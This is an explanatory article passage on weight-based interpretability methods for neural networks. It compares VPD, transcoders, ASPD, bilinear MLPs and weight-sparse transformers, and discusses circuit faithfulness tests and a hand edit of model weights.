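When the researchers trained transcoders on the final predictions too, VPD's advantage disappeared. The transcoders' results now depended heavily on their input, which was either the original model's activations or activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows the rise in loss.

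| | Tested on original activations | Tested with earlier errors included |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors included | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

Transcoders trained with errors from earlier layers included seem to have learned to compensate for each other's mistakes, which the original layers don't do. VPD is less accurate than the best transcoders but much more stable, and stability is better evidence than accuracy that a replacement works like the original.

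Feature splitting also seems to be much less of a problem. Between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces stayed in use as the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the usual. With transcoders, the number of features in use grew roughly in line with the number available.

VPD gave less consistent results than transcoders when retrained from different random starting points. The best match for a piece's writing vector in another run had an average cosine similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.81 for features of transcoders trained in the usual way. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a model may have many equally good decompositions. If so, a piece reflects one possible way of dividing up the computation and isn't uniquely the part of the model that does a particular job.

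### Six pieces or 150?

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. To find which pieces matter for this prediction, the researchers searched for a small set that preserves it. Six pieces were enough when they removed all the others, and the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

Two of the six pieces are in the first MLP layer and respond to "princess". Two attention pieces carry the information that she is female to the next position, where two pieces in the third MLP layer respond to the verb "lost" and promote pronouns. With six similar pieces taken from "The prince lost", the model predicts "his" even for the princess prompt.

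But an attack that restored some of the removed pieces lowered the probability of "her" to less than 0.0005. A set that withstood attacks somewhat better needed 150 pieces, and the probability still fell to 0.443. The six pieces are enough to produce the answer only because the test also removes everything that pushes towards other answers. Most circuit studies also remove or average everything outside the circuit at once, so their small circuits may be incomplete in the same way.

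### A hand edit, and the missing nonlinear step

Since the pieces are made of weights, researchers can edit them directly. One piece of an MLP output matrix is active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". Bushnaq and colleagues replaced its writing vector with one that promotes "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

The researchers compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard way to train a small correction to a matrix. A correction trained on ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. One trained on 947 examples disturbed both less. The researchers also chose emoticons because the model had pieces devoted to them, so the experiment shows that hand edits are possible, not that they are the best option.

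VPD also doesn't yet explain the step between W_in and W_out in each MLP layer, so it breaks up the matrices but not the whole computation. Pieces of W_in write to the neurons, the activation function acts on the sum of what they write, and pieces of W_out read the resulting activations. A rough measure of overlap suggests that most pairs of W_in pieces hardly interact at the neurons. The exceptions include a few pieces that are active nearly all the time, and the second layer has many more interactions than the others.

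### Larger models, weaker guarantees

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, apply a related method, ASPD, to larger models. It ties each piece to a feature of the model's activations. An encoder like that of a sparse autoencoder turns the activations into a short list of active features, and each feature switches one piece on or off. For an input *x*, the pieces then have to reproduce the matrix's own output:

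$$Wx \approx \sum_c g_c\,(v_c\cdot x)\,u_c$$

where *g* is 0 or 1. Training also requires the features to reconstruct the activations they came from. This gives the pieces a learning signal at the matrix itself, so it doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers.

To measure how coherent the pieces are, the researchers showed a language model four texts that activate a piece and one that activates a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

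| Matrix | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input, layer 0 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output, layer 13 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, attention output, layer 17 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

ASPD clearly beats VPD here. But VPD needs careful tuning for each new model, so its near-chance scores may partly reflect the settings used. The test also covers only one matrix in each model, and the one in Qwen belongs to an attention layer. Cao and colleagues decomposed only one model throughout, GPT-2 small, which they split into 442,368 pieces. In its eighth MLP layer, they found an input piece for broadcasters such as NBC and Fox that interacts strongly with an output piece for news in general.

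They also tried removing pieces from the Qwen matrix to change chosen features of its output. The change in a chosen feature was only about 5% of the change in the others, though this ratio was 6.7 times what it was when they removed random pieces.

VPD's pieces count as parts of the original weights because they must add up to the matrix and the inactive ones must be removable in any combination. ASPD drops both requirements. Cao and colleagues tried adding them and found mixed or negative effects. They also point out that a transcoder is a special case of ASPD. ASPD may therefore have some of the weaknesses of transcoders, including feature splitting, and its success in larger models is little evidence that VPD would work there.

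### Bilinear layers

Another option is to change the architecture. A bilinear MLP is a gated MLP without the activation function, so its only nonlinear step is that each neuron multiplies its two readings of the input. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use this to analyse the layer without running any text through it. Choose a direction in the output, such as the one that promotes a particular token. The layer's effect in that direction is a sum of products of pairs of input numbers, which you can write with a symmetric matrix *Q* and split into eigenvectors *e* with eigenvalues *λ*:

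$$x^{T}Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2$$

The eigenvectors are at right angles and don't interact, so each one makes its own separate contribution.

Here is a case with two neurons that both promote "Prize". The input number *x*₁ stands for "Nobel" and *x*₂ for "Peace". Neuron 1 multiplies *x*₁ by *x*₁ + 4*x*₂, and neuron 2 multiplies *x*₂ by itself. The score for "Prize" is

$$x_1(x_1+4x_2) + x_2^2 = x^{T}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix}x$$

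This matrix has an eigenvalue of 3 for the direction (1, 1)/√2 and −1 for the direction (1, −1)/√2, so the score is also

$$\tfrac{3}{2}(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1-x_2)^2$$

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum direction | Difference direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobel" only, (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| "Peace" only, (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Both, (1, 1) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
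| Both negative, (−1, −1) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The individual neurons respond differently to the two words, but the eigenvectors show that the layer as a whole responds to both in the same way. It responds strongly when the words occur together and subtracts a little when only one is present. The last row shows that, because of the squaring, an eigenvector gives the same result for an input and its exact opposite.

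*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) had already introduced this use of eigenvectors, partly because autoencoders depend on the data used to train them and may behave unpredictably on other data. Pearce and colleagues tested it mostly on small image classifiers. In one that recognises handwritten digits, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. For the digit 5, the two most important eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top. When the researchers retrained the classifier, the most important eigenvectors were similar to the original ones, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

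The results for language models are more limited. One is a small circuit that flips the sentiment of the predicted next word after "not". The analysis that found it used sparse autoencoders to supply the input and output features, so it no longer relied on weights alone. The eigenvectors also describe only one layer. Two bilinear layers in a row multiply up to four input numbers together, and three multiply up to eight, so a whole model has no such simple formula, even without attention and normalisation.

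Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear layers perform better than plain ReLU layers and nearly match SwiGLU, with equal loss for the same training time and marginally higher loss for the same amount of data.

### Models with very few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream.

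They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss when each part of the model outside the circuit was fixed at its average activation. At the same target loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model equally good at predicting code.

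The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron has a positive activation on both single and double opening quotation marks, and another has a positive activation on double marks and a negative one on single marks. An attention head later uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type. The two neurons and the parts of the head used in the circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so a researcher might find this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

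Another circuit, mostly in attention layers, determines whether the model closes one list or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model fail to close the outer list. Long lists did cause this error, both in their model and in ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is stronger evidence than a small circuit alone, since the circuits rely on the kind of averaging test that the princess example casts doubt on. The researchers say that their circuits don't pass the strictest tests of faithfulness. More complex tasks also gave messier circuits, with concepts spread over several nodes.

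Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Wider models improve the trade-off between capability and readability, but the researchers have struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

### Exactness or scale?

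Bilinear layers seem to offer the best tradeoff, since they give an exact description of each layer with almost no loss in capability. But developers have to choose them before training, and the exact description can still be long. The digit classifiers needed only a few eigenvectors per output, whereas a language model scores tens of thousands of tokens and has many layers between the input and the answer. In sparse models, researchers have come closer to explaining a complete path from input to answer, but only for tasks that are easy for models that need much less compute.

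Neither design is an option for an existing model such as Llama 3.1 8B. VPD could work in principle, but its 10,000 pieces describe only about 28 million weights. If the number of pieces grew in proportion, a model with 7 billion such weights would need about 2.5 million pieces, and the helper network might have to grow too. For now, researchers studying a model of that size have to either accept an approximation, such as ASPD or a transcoder, or work with its neurons.

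Gao and colleagues tried to get around this by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. Researchers could eventually use a sparse model in this way to understand a larger one. But the sparse model would then be another fitted replacement, and they would again have to show that the original computes its answers in the same way.
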